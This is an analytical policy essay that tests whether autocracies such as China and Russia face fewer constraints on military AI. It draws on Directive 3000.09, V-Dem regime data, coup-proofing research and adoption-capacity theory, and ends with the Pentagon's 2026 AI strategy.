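# Do autocracies face fewer constraints on military AI? The evidence

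## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Military AI is machine-learning and related software that armed forces use for anything from logistics and intelligence analysis to targeting and weapons. Officials, executives and analysts in democracies often claim that autocracies, above all China and Russia, face fewer constraints in building and using it, and so will move faster and take more risks. Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, gave an early version of this claim in a speech on 14 December 2015 at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He offered "a hypothesis" that authoritarian regimes see people as the weak link, do not trust them, and "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" (*Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, 2015). He cited a Soviet plan for a fully automated strike system as precedent.

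Work's hypothesis gives distrust as the cause and does not mention courts, voters or parliaments. Work did not expect the result to help the regimes, and thought soldiers who had grown up with technology in a democracy would beat those who had grown up with it under authoritarian rule. The more familiar version of the claim starts from missing oversight. Lorna Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, gives its current form in the essay *The 30-Day problem*: authoritarian regimes can order AI into use across government without parliamentary debate, public consultation or judicial review. Enow was responding to an order from a democracy, the Pentagon's January 2026 instruction to its own organisation to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release.

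In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) dispute the same assumption, using evidence about domestic surveillance. China has built one of the most elaborate censorship and monitoring systems in history, yet the China Dissent Monitor, a project that counts protests, has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent. This evidence applies to armies only by analogy, but it illustrates a difference that the claim does not distinguish, between a government's freedom to deploy a technology and the results it gets.

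### Military AI and the human in the loop

Some military AI is not part of a weapon. Existing work describes one example, a programme at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency called Coherence Out of Chaos, in which software sorts incoming satellite data and suggests what human analysts should examine more closely. This is a simple decision-support system because a person makes the decisions.

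Targeting software is more directly involved in the use of force. According to *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College's press, the Russian Z-16E reconnaissance drone carries machine-vision algorithms that detect, identify and track targets automatically. It works alongside the Lancet, a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target).

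An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed one in February 2025, a loitering munition called the V2U. It reportedly uses AI to find, choose and strike targets where jamming has cut the radio link. Autonomy does not require modern AI, though. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, and it arguably meets the same definition.

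Analysts usually sort weapons by where the human stands in relation to the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) matches the terms to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons:

- **In the loop:** the weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous.
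- **On the loop:** the weapon can select and engage by itself, while an operator watches and can halt it.
- **Out of the loop:** the weapon selects and engages with no further intervention by an operator.

US policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does, as the political scientist and former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this means a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own. So one of the best-known constraints on a democracy is partly a misreading of its policy. The wording may also change, since in mid-2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

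These labels depend on the rules for using a weapon as well as on its design. The American firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and the drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission unaided. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. A military could drop that rule without changing the drone, so photographs and specifications cannot establish how much autonomy a country allows.

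### Three kinds of constraint

A constraint is anything that stops, slows or narrows the development, fielding or use of a military AI system. Popular versions of the claim mostly refer to one kind, but there are at least two others.

*Accountability limits* come from outside the executive. Law, courts, parliament, the press and voters can impose them, and so can companies or employees free to refuse a contract.

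*Political-control limits* arise because a ruler must keep the armed forces loyal and unable to act against him. A ruler who fears a coup may purge able officers, set up rival forces, promote for loyalty, or keep units from sharing information. Each of these measures can hinder software that needs shared data and commanders the ruler trusts to act on it. The same fear might also make machines attractive as substitutes for officers, which is Work's idea.

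*Capacity limits* are shortages of money, chips, data, skilled people and organisation, and they affect every type of government. The US Army reorganised its divisions for a nuclear battlefield in 1956, but the technology the concept required was out of reach, and the Army returned to its old structure five years later. Work recalled that in the 1970s US planners bet on precision weapons built on advanced information technology because they judged, correctly, that the Soviet Union could not follow. He did not expect the same bet to succeed with AI, because the commercial sector drives its development and everyone can buy it.

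A state with fewer constraints will not necessarily develop military AI faster. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* describes the steady improvement of Russia's Lancet and its companion drones as "innovation driven by constraint", but acknowledges that not every constraint has this effect. A testing requirement delays a weapon, but it may also make the weapon more likely to work and troops more willing to use it.

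### Four claims in one

The claim about autocracies and military AI contains four statements:

1. Autocracies face fewer accountability limits.
2. Autocracies face fewer constraints in total.
3. They therefore adopt military AI faster.
4. They therefore use it less safely.

People arguing about the claim often defend the statement about accountability and then treat all four statements as established. But fewer accountability limits mean fewer constraints in total only if political-control and capacity limits do not make up the difference. A state with few constraints of any kind may still adopt military AI slowly because it has no pressing use for it or has spent its money on the wrong systems. Fewer constraints lead to unsafe use only if the missing constraints were the ones that kept use safe and nothing else keeps it safe. For example, a ruler who wants to approve every strike order himself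 has reasons to keep humans in the loop that are unrelated to the law of war. Work's hypothesis predicts riskier weapons for reasons that do not involve law or accountability.

"Faster" here means faster adoption, which is when units take a technology into regular use. Buying a system is acquisition, and showing it at a parade, a trade fair or an exercise is display; neither is evidence that any unit relies on it. Work's own history includes a case where a display changed an adversary's calculations years before adoption was complete. In 1977 the United States demonstrated a precision strike technology called Assault Breaker. The Soviet military ran a large exercise to work out what it might mean, and within five years the head of the Soviet General Staff had concluded that such weapons would be as effective as tactical nuclear ones in blocking Soviet aims. By Work's account, the United States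 was only completing the programme when the Soviet Union collapsed.

Work proposed to use display in the same way with AI: "We will reveal to deter and conceal for warfighting advantage." If the Pentagon chooses what to reveal for its effect on rivals, there is no reason to think Beijing and Moscow do otherwise. As evidence of Russian intentions, Work quoted General Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, as saying that a fully robotic unit might be possible in the near future. The remark is evidence of ambition, but not of acquisition or adoption.

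"Less safely" is the hardest part of the claim to measure. Two standards from Directive 3000.09 would suit any army. One is whether testers have tried a weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. The other is whether the weapon breaks off or asks an operator when it cannot complete an attack as its commander intended. Accident counts are less reliable, because even a careless army will have few accidents with a system it has barely adopted. A fair comparison would adjust for how much each army uses the system.

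### Measuring regime type

Regime type is where a state falls between democracy and autocracy, and researchers usually measure it with an index. The older Polity index scores states from −10 to +10. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), at the University of Gothenburg, draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and has two components. The electoral component covers free and fair elections and the freedoms of expression and association that make them meaningful. The liberal component covers legislative and judicial checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law.

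V-Dem also sorts countries into four classes. Closed autocracies hold no real multiparty elections for their top offices, while electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections that are not free or fair. Electoral democracies hold free and fair elections, and liberal democracies also have effective checks on the executive. Nord and colleagues counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. They treat 21 countries near the dividing line as a grey zone, so the number of democracies could be from 74 to 95.

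| Country | V-Dem class, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| China | Closed autocracy |
| Russia, Iran, India, Türkiye | Electoral autocracy |
| United States, Israel | Electoral democracy |

The table does not fit the usual picture of the contest well. It classes India and Türkiye as autocracies, along with Russia, though Türkiye belongs to NATO and American officials who warn about autocracies don't mean either country. In 2025 the United States lost its classification as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Its score for legislative constraints on the executive fell by a third that year, to the lowest level in more than a century.

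That decline offers a way to test the claim. If accountability limits hold back military AI, American adoption should speed up as they weaken. The country's wealth, chips and engineers have not changed much in the meantime, so they are unlikely to explain a speed-up. The test is imperfect because a new administration brought new priorities for AI along with the weaker checks.

A more basic limitation is that the index's liberal component measures the accountability limits that courts and legislatures impose, so the statement that autocracies face fewer of them is close to true by definition. Whether those limits apply to military AI, in democracies or anywhere else, remains an open question. The index also does not measure how much a ruler distrusts his generals or whether the army can hire programmers.

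### What stands in the way of a test

Only a handful of states have serious military AI programmes, so there are few cases for large statistical comparisons. Comparative work on AI across regimes is scarce even outside the armed forces. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), one of the few systematic comparisons, traces AI systems that assist repression through ten stages from design to deployment. It finds that the features that enable repression do not correspond neatly to regime type. Researchers can also study older technologies such as armed drones, where many more states have already made their choice, but they must then assume that AI will spread in a similar way.

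Wealth and war make it hard to isolate the effect of regime type in the few available cases. China is rich and at peace, while Russia is poorer and fighting a large war, and either difference could explain a gap in adoption that an observer attributes to the regime. The fighting in Ukraine shows how strongly war can drive adoption. Russia's V2U drone can operate where jamming has cut off its operators. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used drones to strike airfields deep inside Russia. Operators picked the final target groups, but onboard AI could keep the drones on course after the radio signal failed. The two systems allow different degrees of autonomy, but jamming explains the demand for both without reference to regime type.

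Secrecy affects every country, including democracies. The Congressional Research Service could say only that the United States "is not known to" have lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory, and Just Security notes that the Pentagon has not directly said that it isn't deploying them. Even combat use may not establish whether a weapon acted autonomously. UN investigators reported in 2021 on the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, in Libya. Some analysts concluded that it had operated with full autonomy, which its manufacturer, STM, disputes.

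Visibility bias also distorts comparisons between countries, because democracies publish their delays and disputes, which makes their constraints easier to see. The US Congress requires the Secretary of Defense to notify its defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, and to report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. This requirement is public even if the reports are not. In February 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, partly over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, became public. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and that the Secretary of Defense moved to designate it a supply-chain risk. If a Chinese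 or Russian supplier raised a similar objection, outsiders would probably never hear of it.

The bias gets worse as a regime becomes more autocratic, because researchers can see less. Media censorship is the most common tactic among governments moving in that direction, and Nord and colleagues find it in 32 of 44 such countries. The bias affects the four statements differently. Hidden disputes and delays make autocracies look less constrained and quicker than they are, and hidden accidents make them look safer.

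The best remedy is evidence that governments did not produce for an audience, such as tender notices, technical journals and captured equipment, along with independent counts like the China Dissent Monitor's count of protests. Outsiders have learned a lot about Russia from captured weapons but almost nothing about China, which has not fought a major war since 1979, so they rely far more on documents to study Chinese adoption.

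## The three positions and where they disagree

Because there is so little direct evidence from China and Russia, arguments about military AI there rest mostly on three competing ideas about how governments behave. According to the *fewer-constraints view*, autocracies lack the checks that slow democracies down, so they move faster and take more risks. According to the *different-constraints view*, an autocrat is not constrained by courts and voters but has to guard against his own officers, and his precautions hinder military AI. According to the *capacity view*, whether a state adopts a technology depends on its wealth, the threats it faces and its organisation, and regime type has little further effect.

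Some people hold parts of all three positions. In Douthat's *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century* (2026), a New York Times interview, Christian Brose, the president and chief strategy officer of Anduril, discussed the fear that adversaries will gain an advantage by taking humans out of the loop. He thought there was "a degree to which that's real". He blamed Russia's early failure in Ukraine largely on "the character of their regime". He also called military bureaucracies, including the American one, "inherently conservative". These remarks are compatible because each concerns a different kind of constraint, but they lead to different forecasts.

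### Fewer constraints

Those who think autocracies face fewer constraints argue that in China or Russia, no court, legislature, newspaper or company can reliably stop a programme once the ruler has decided on it. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* states, "Authoritarian governance eliminates democratic accountability constraints that slow Western acquisition."

American defence-technology executives talk mostly about companies and their employees. In April 2026 Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies, posted a 22-point manifesto based on a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska. Palantir warned that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about AI weapons. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*, read this as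 a reply to employee resistance. In 2018, after staff protests, Google declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and Palantir took over the work. The German broadcaster DW quotes another of the points, that AI weapons are coming anyway and the remaining question is "who will build them and for what purpose".

Karp and Zamiska argue in *The Technological Republic* (2025) that the engineers best able to build AI weapons are also the most reluctant to do it. They contrast this with the decades after the Second World War, when all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles came, for a time, from Santa Clara County in California, and when the United States founded NASA within a year of the Soviet Sputnik launch. The contrast doesn't support an argument about regime type, because the United States was a democracy in 1957 too, and its companies could refuse government work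 then as they can now. Karp and Zamiska themselves say that engineers' attitudes changed, and they hope to change them back by persuasion.

Others stress that Chinese engineers have no choice. A former Palantir colleague of Anduril's founders told The Free Press in 2024 that China's best people "were being forced to work with the Chinese military" while America's were saying no. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, met a refusal in the dispute with Anthropic. According to SecurityWeek, he came to regard the company's limits on autonomous weapons as an irrational obstacle as the Pentagon sought to give its drone swarms more autonomy to compete with China. He told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon would follow existing laws and regulations but would not let suppliers set its rules. His complaint concerns only one accountability limit, a company's freedom to refuse.

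Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, makes a broader claim. In March 2026 he told Axios that China has "the will at the top" and is using "certain structural advantages" to put AI into its armed forces, police and surveillance system faster than the United States can, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Palmer Luckey Warns US Lead Over China In AI Is 'Extremely Small'*. But he was comparing whole governments, and he named the Pentagon as the part of the American government furthest along in using AI, so the gap may be smaller for armies than for police forces and ministries. Luckey, Karp and Brose also have a financial interest in the matter, since all three sell to the Pentagon. Anduril had won a $20 billion contract from it days before the interview.

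In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), Dan Wang calls the United States a "lawyerly society" and China an "engineering state", and he thinks these habits shape how each country approaches AI. He writes that American laboratories lead their Chinese rivals by six to nine months and that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity. Any Chinese advantage would therefore have to lie in putting models to use.

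A further argument is that autocracies have an advantage in data. The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries' AI advantage* says that a government that watches its population creates demand for facial recognition and gives the firms it hires access to enormous stores of public and private data. It cites research by David Yang and co-authors, who found that Chinese AI firms with government contracts tend to be more innovative and more successful commercially. The United Arab Emirates has let firms train models on anonymised hospital records. The article concedes that such countries have privacy laws, but argues that enforcement yields to the national goal of developing AI when the two conflict. Qi, in *AI Favors Autocracy, But Democracies Can Still Fight Back*, calls the data advantage "absolute" but weighs it against a shortage of computing power.

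The data argument is stronger for surveillance than for weapons. Faces and hospital records do little to help software identify a camouflaged launcher or a submarine. Brose said the large AI companies are eager to work with Anduril because it has military data they could never collect from the internet. Armed forces get such data from exercises and war, and war gives Russia a source that China lacks.

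On this view, an autocrat also suffers less for mistakes. He faces no free press and no real election, so he can field a weapon early and accept that it will sometimes fail or kill the wrong people. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* describes Russian development of the Lancet in these terms. The manufacturer's engineers learn from each strike and respond to operators' complaints within weeks, without formal certification. But if voters punish leaders for casualties, elected leaders also have more reason than autocrats to send machines in place of soldiers. Brose makes this case for Anduril's uncrewed fighter, arguing that a commander can take risks with it that he would never take with a pilot in a $100 million aircraft. Sensitivity to casualties may slow testing in a democracy while raising demand for the weapons being tested.

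*Constraint Breeds Lethality* also compares speed, claiming that Western programmes take five to ten years while adversaries adapt in cycles of six to 18 months. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the first figure covers a weapon's development from concept to deployment, while the second covers changes to weapons already in use. The article acknowledges that it infers how China's system works from outside indicators. One of these is a pair of articles on "dissipative warfare" that Wang Ronghui published in the *PLA Daily* in 2023 and 2025, about how to wear down an enemy's military, political and economic systems faster than the enemy can respond. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* reads them as a plan to strike during the delays that Western review procedures create. They are better evidence of how a Chinese military writer sees Western armies than of how quickly the PLA can act.

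### Different constraints

An autocrat's soldiers are among the people best placed to overthrow him, and he may organise the armed forces with that danger in mind. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge worked out the military consequences in *The Dictator's Army* (2015). She asked why some authoritarian armies fight well while others, sometimes with better equipment, fight badly. Her answer depends on which threat the ruler fears more, a foreign enemy or a coup, and she traces the effects through four areas of military organisation:

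- **Promotion.** A ruler who fears a coup promotes officers for loyalty or family ties. A ruler who fears defeat promotes them for competence.
- **Training.** Large realistic exercises prepare units for war, but they also put armed troops on the move under ambitious commanders, so a fearful ruler restricts them.
- **Command.** A fearful ruler keeps decisions at the top and splits authority among rival organisations. Armies that fight well let junior commanders act.
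- **Information.** Officers who talk freely to each other can learn from mistakes. They can also plot, so a fearful ruler makes reports travel up to him and discourages units from sharing them.

Talmadge tested this on two pairs of countries. North Vietnam's army, which had to fight a war and posed little danger to the party that ran it, promoted officers and trained troops for combat. South Vietnam had lavish American equipment, but its leaders' fear of coups left it with a mostly poor army. In the Iran–Iraq War, Saddam Hussein began with heavy coup-proofing, and his army performed badly. As the risk of defeat grew, he loosened the restrictions on part of it, and those units fought much better in the last stage of the war. On this argument, coup-proofing weakens armies, but not every autocracy does it, and a ruler can reverse it when he has enough reason to.

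All four areas affect AI, though Talmadge did not write about it. Officers who understand software lose out where loyalty decides promotion. Units that seldom train together produce little shared data and rarely find out how a system fails. Tight control over command and information denies software shared data and denies commanders the freedom to act on its advice.

Holders of this view also expect subordinates in autocracies to hide bad news. An officer whose career depends on pleasing a superior has reason to report that a new system works even when it doesn't. Contractors and officers in democracies have the same temptation, but auditors, legislators and reporters can expose them. Where no one can expose false readiness reports, they also become false training data. In Brose's account, Russia's leaders assumed in 2022 that Ukraine would be "a cakewalk" and did not plan for a war that might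 last months or years. On this view, the institutions that delay a weapon in a democracy are also likely to reveal that it doesn't work, so a ruler who avoids the delay is less likely to find out about the problem.

Carrozza and colleagues describe something comparable in domestic control. The Chinese Communist Party uses software but still relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations to keep control, and citizens who know that software monitors and censors them may come to trust the institutions behind it less. Carrozza and colleagues argue that autocracies also depend on trust, whether in ideology, party structures or the credibility of repression. They do not discuss armies, but an officer who believes that a command system also monitors his loyalty would have a similar reason to feed it what his superiors want to see.

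People who agree that distrust matters disagree about whether it favours or hinders military AI. Work, who expected it to favour machines, gave a further reason at a Washington Post event, according to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*. He said autonomous weapons might appeal to authoritarian regimes because they would leave the power to act with a few leaders. Foreign Affairs' *The Digital Dictators* (2020) describes AI replacing people in policing too. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had almost 100,000 regular employees and at least half a million informants in a country of about 16 million people. AI surveillance can now monitor a population with far fewer people. A ruler might therefore welcome a drone swarm that obeys only headquarters but block a network that lets colonels coordinate.

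The forecast for any country depends on how much its ruler fears his officers, which outsiders can only estimate. The Communist Party has kept control of the PLA since 1949, so China could resemble North Vietnam more than South Vietnam. Xi Jinping's purges of senior commanders suggest the opposite, though a purge may reflect either distrust or confidence that nobody can resist.

### Wealth, threat and organisation

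*Constraint Breeds Lethality* blames democratic accountability for much of the West's delay, yet it recommends five reforms that the Pentagon could make under its existing authorities and budget. If that is right, much of the delay comes from the Pentagon's own habits and procedures. The article also concedes that "any military could theoretically adopt any model's optimization logic", which is close to the capacity view.

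The fullest statement of this view is Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). His adoption-capacity theory explains which states and armed groups adopt a military innovation, and how soon, by comparing two requirements of the innovation with what each can supply.

The money a military needs to adopt a technology, which Horowitz calls financial intensity, depends on the cost of each unit and on whether the technology has civilian uses. If it does, the civilian market has already paid for much of the development, which the military would otherwise have to fund in full.

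The other demand is for organisational change. Some innovations fit into existing units, while others require a force to retrain, promote different people and give up the kind of fighting it takes pride in. Horowitz calls the ability to make such changes organisational capital, and he estimates it from three features. Change is harder for a force that defines its task narrowly and easier for one that spends more on experiments. Older organisations usually struggle because they have accumulated groups that can block a reform.

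Innovations that need little money and little organisational change should spread quickly and widely. If an innovation is expensive but fits existing units, rich states will get it first. Cheap innovations that require a lot of organisational change favour young and flexible organisations. Horowitz's example is suicide bombing, which some older militant groups never took up although they could easily afford it. Few states will ever manage innovations that need a lot of both, such as aircraft carriers. Regime type is not one of the theory's main variables.

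Horowitz also expects states to respond to threat, since a state with no use for a weapon won't take on the burden of adopting it. Ukraine is the obvious case. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* calls its forces the world's fastest-adapting user of military AI and attributes this to the danger of national defeat, which led officials and the public to accept risks they would reject in peacetime.

American experience gives the capacity view some support. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, uses the example of autonomous drones to identify eight bottlenecks: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucratic processes, political obstacles, industrial challenges, testing requirements, integration difficulties, and oversight. Oversight is an accountability limit and political obstacles may be one, but any army could face the other six. The list doesn't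 establish how much each bottleneck matters, and a single one could cause more delay than the other seven together.

Brose gave an example in which accountability seems to play no part. Over ten years the United States tripled its spending on missiles such as the Patriot and the Tomahawk, but production rose by only 14 percent in one case he cited and 23 percent in another. Congress had provided the money, but there were too few factories able to make complicated weapons in quantity.

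The spread of cheap technology suggests the same thing. The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2026) argues that drones and AI are letting smaller states and non-state groups strike at stronger opponents, and that the United States will not have the kind of lead in them that it had in stealth aircraft and precision weapons. Militias have no regime type, so something else must explain why they have drones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016) warned that a focus on wealthy democracies could miss such trends.

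The theory becomes circular if an analyst decides that an army lacked organisational capital because it failed to adopt something, so Horowitz looks for measures that an analyst can take beforehand. A second difficulty is that regime type may itself affect organisation. Coup-proofing produces armies that promote the wrong people and do not experiment, and those armies would score low on Horowitz's measures of organisational capital. Someone who holds the capacity view can accept this but, unlike a follower of Talmadge, expects that among states with similar wealth and threats, the political causes of poor organisation will matter less than ordinary ones, such as age, habit and rivalry between services.

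### A cheap drone and a joint command system

The theory's forecasts differ considerably between kinds of military AI. A small attack drone with software that recognises targets, such as Russia's Lancet, is near one extreme. A Lancet costs about $30,000 to $35,000, while an American Reaper drone costs more than $30 million. Lancets have contained Nvidia Jetson modules, small commercial computers that Russia obtained by smuggling. Much of the underlying technology is civilian, so most states and many armed groups can afford such drones.

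The organisational demand starts low, since a brigade can add a few drone teams without changing how the rest of it fights. The demand rises as the army comes to rely on drones, because the enemy jams them and the software has to change. Ukraine's Brave1 programme gets new drones and vision software from developers to units within weeks, and developers work close to the front so they can update the software under fire. An army that buys 10,000 drones without such arrangements may find them useless a few months later.

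Adoption-capacity theory predicts that almost everyone will come to use cheap drones in simple ways, and that armies under pressure to change will be the first to use them effectively on a large scale. It also explains how the United States could be late to adopt them. American forces have plenty of money for research, but they are old organisations built around a small number of very advanced weapons, and drones that soldiers use up by the thousand fit badly with that. A rich autocracy as attached to big platforms would have the same trouble.

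A joint command system is near the other extreme. This software combines data from army, navy and air force sensors into one picture of the battle and proposes which weapon should attack which target. Brose described how Anduril's Lattice software does this on a smaller scale for air defence. It takes in radar, camera and signals data, separates birds from drones and civilian aircraft from military ones, tracks each object, and can assign a weapon to it if the human operator wants.

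Extending this to a whole armed force is very expensive. The state needs satellites, secure radio links that survive jamming, and large amounts of computing power, although it can buy some of the software from commercial firms. The organisational changes are even more demanding. The services have to agree on common data formats. A ship's captain must be ready to fire based on data from an army radar, and a general must accept that an officer of another service may direct his missiles. Staffs have to learn when to trust the software. Brose said that operators will not use systems that behave unpredictably.

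Since both demands are high, the theory predicts few adopters, long delays and a large advantage for any state that succeeds. The United States has the money and long experience of joint operations, but its powerful armed services protect their own programmes. China has the money but much less combat experience. Russia would struggle with the cost.

Talmadge's argument also suggests that a ruler afraid of a coup might buy a joint command network that sends information up to him and orders back down but leaves out the links between units. The full network would give hundreds of officers the same information and a way to act together, which such a ruler works hard to prevent. The argument adds hardly any prediction about drones, because a drone team only gives a lieutenant a weapon. The limited network would look much like the full one in a tender notice or on parade, and only the way units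 use it would show the difference.

### What each view predicts

| View | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer constraints | Moves fastest from a new model to regular use, and removes humans wherever that gains speed | Fields weapons early and tests them in combat, with chips as the main limit | Fields weapons more slowly because of reviews, legislators and reluctant firms |
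| Different constraints | Does well with tools that obey headquarters, and badly where junior officers must share data and decide | Acts on false reports, but improves if its leaders come to fear defeat more than a coup | Takes longer to approve systems, but finds faults sooner and delegates more easily |
| Capacity | Moves quickly where money and factories are enough, and slowly where the services must reorganise | Moves quickly with cheap drones because of the war, and slowly with costly systems | Leads in models, computing power and joint command, but is slow with cheap drones |

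Several outcomes would fit more than one view. Russian success with cheap drones would fit the fewer-constraints view, because Russia has little oversight, and the capacity view, because Russia is at war and the drones are cheap. A slow Chinese joint command system would fit both the capacity view and the different-constraints view, which doubt an autocratic advantage. Analysts can therefore learn more from the cause of the speed or delay than from the speed. Complaints from Chinese officers that their data formats don't match would support the capacity view, whereas orders from their superiors not to share the data would support the different-constraints view.

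The Anthropic dispute can be used to support more than one position. On the fewer-constraints view, an American company denied its government something that a Chinese company could not have denied. But Fortune (2026) reported in March that the armed forces were still using Anthropic's model to help identify targets in the war with Iran, during a six-month period in which the Pentagon was to phase it out. Someone who holds the capacity view would take this as evidence that the refusal had so far had little effect on the military. The dispute is less relevant to the different-constraints view, since no ruler's safety was at stake.

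The predictions part on seven points:

1. **Outside checks in democracies.** On the fewer-constraints view, courts, legislatures and firms have stopped or narrowed actual programmes, and adoption should speed up where those checks weaken. The capacity view traces most delay to procurement, industry and habit, and expects a firm's refusal to change the supplier more often than the programme, as happened when Palantir took on Google's work for Project Maven.
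2. **Chinese rules.** If the fewer-constraints view is right, Chinese rules on AI will exempt the armed forces or give way whenever they get in the way of a military goal. The different-constraints view predicts firm rules about who may give orders, because these protect the party. According to the capacity view, the PLA will have testing and reliability rules much like those of any large army.
3. **Distrust of officers.** Work expected distrust to push rulers towards automation. Talmadge's argument suggests that it will also keep them from sharing data and delegating decisions, on which much military AI depends. The capacity view gives distrust a small part either way.
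4. **The pace of Chinese adoption.** The fewer-constraints view predicts short intervals between a new model, a purchase and regular use by units, for every type of system. The capacity view predicts short intervals only for systems that demand little reorganisation. The different-constraints view predicts many purchases that never lead to shared use across units.
5. **Russia.** With few legal limits and a major war, Russia should be among the leaders if accountability is what mostly holds armies back. If money, chips and skilled people matter more, it should do well with a few cheap weapons and poorly with anything that needs a large network.
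6. **Earlier weapons.** If regime type matters much, autocracies should have acquired past military technologies sooner than democracies of similar wealth facing similar threats. The capacity view predicts no consistent difference in statistical tests that take wealth and threat into account.
7. **Safety.** The fewer-constraints view expects autocracies to use AI more recklessly because nobody can punish them for accidents. On the different-constraints view, a ruler may keep strike decisions in human hands for his own protection while acting on bad information about how well his systems work. The capacity view links risk mainly to the pressure of war, so that a democracy losing a war would cut corners as readily as an autocracy losing one.

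## How far law and public accountability hold back military AI in democracies

If courts, legislatures and reluctant companies slow democracies down, there should be examples of systems that one of them stopped, narrowed or delayed. The United States in 2026 is the best place to look, since it has the largest defence budget of any democracy and publishes many of its rules. There have been many delays there, but most had other causes.

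### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It is departmental policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The directive requires senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development begins. A similar panel, with the acquisition chief in place of the research chief, must approve it again before units receive it. The panels consider the test plans and results, the legal review and whether commanders will keep enough judgment over the use of force.

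Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, including those that attack only targets an operator has selected and supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a base or ship. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when military need is urgent, but lawyers must still examine the weapon.

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revised directive, told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. He added that it does not cover science and technology work, so a laboratory can research an autonomous weapon without asking the panel. Steckler calls the policy "loose by design" because it leaves so much room to decide what level of human judgment is appropriate.

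It also hardly applies to the military AI that American forces use most. A decision-support system proposes targets and a person chooses among them, so it does not count as an autonomous weapon and needs no senior review. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for closing this gap by treating software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

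The 2023 revision changed little. According to the Department of Defense, it clarified which weapons need the extra review. A larger change may come from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update to the directive on 5 June and requires a review of the text every year. Its 90-day deadline fell on 3 September, but no new text appears to be public, so outsiders can still assess only the 2023 version.

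The Pentagon itself has added to the confusion about what that version requires. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an official saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". Horowitz had corrected that misreading a year earlier.

Congress has mostly asked for information. An enacted law listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, requires the secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days about any waiver of the directive, with the reason, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver will last. Legislators can object, but the law gives them no veto. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate panel has since backed further rules, which will not be binding unless Congress enacts them.

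### The January 2026 memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, sent his commanders a strategy for making the armed forces "AI-first". It is the most direct statement from the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Pentagon, of what its leaders think is slowing them down. Hegseth's list of "blockers" to remove covers obstacles to sharing data, security authorisations for software, testing and certification, contracting, and hiring, but not courts, newspapers or protest movements.

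He created a Barrier Removal Board to deal with them. The board meets monthly under the Pentagon's research chief and can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. Officials who refuse a request for data from the Pentagon's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. Commanders whose exercises make no meaningful use of AI can expect a review of their funding.

Hegseth also told the AI office to make meeting the 30-day deadline for fielding new models a main criterion when it buys them. He gave the acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A company that signs such a contract can't forbid a use that the law allows.

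Hegseth, who ranked delay as a worse risk than imperfect alignment, could act by memorandum because the Pentagon itself had written most of the rules he attacked. A rule that the Pentagon can suspend at a monthly meeting does not hold it accountable, even if officials wrote the rule to reassure Congress or the public.

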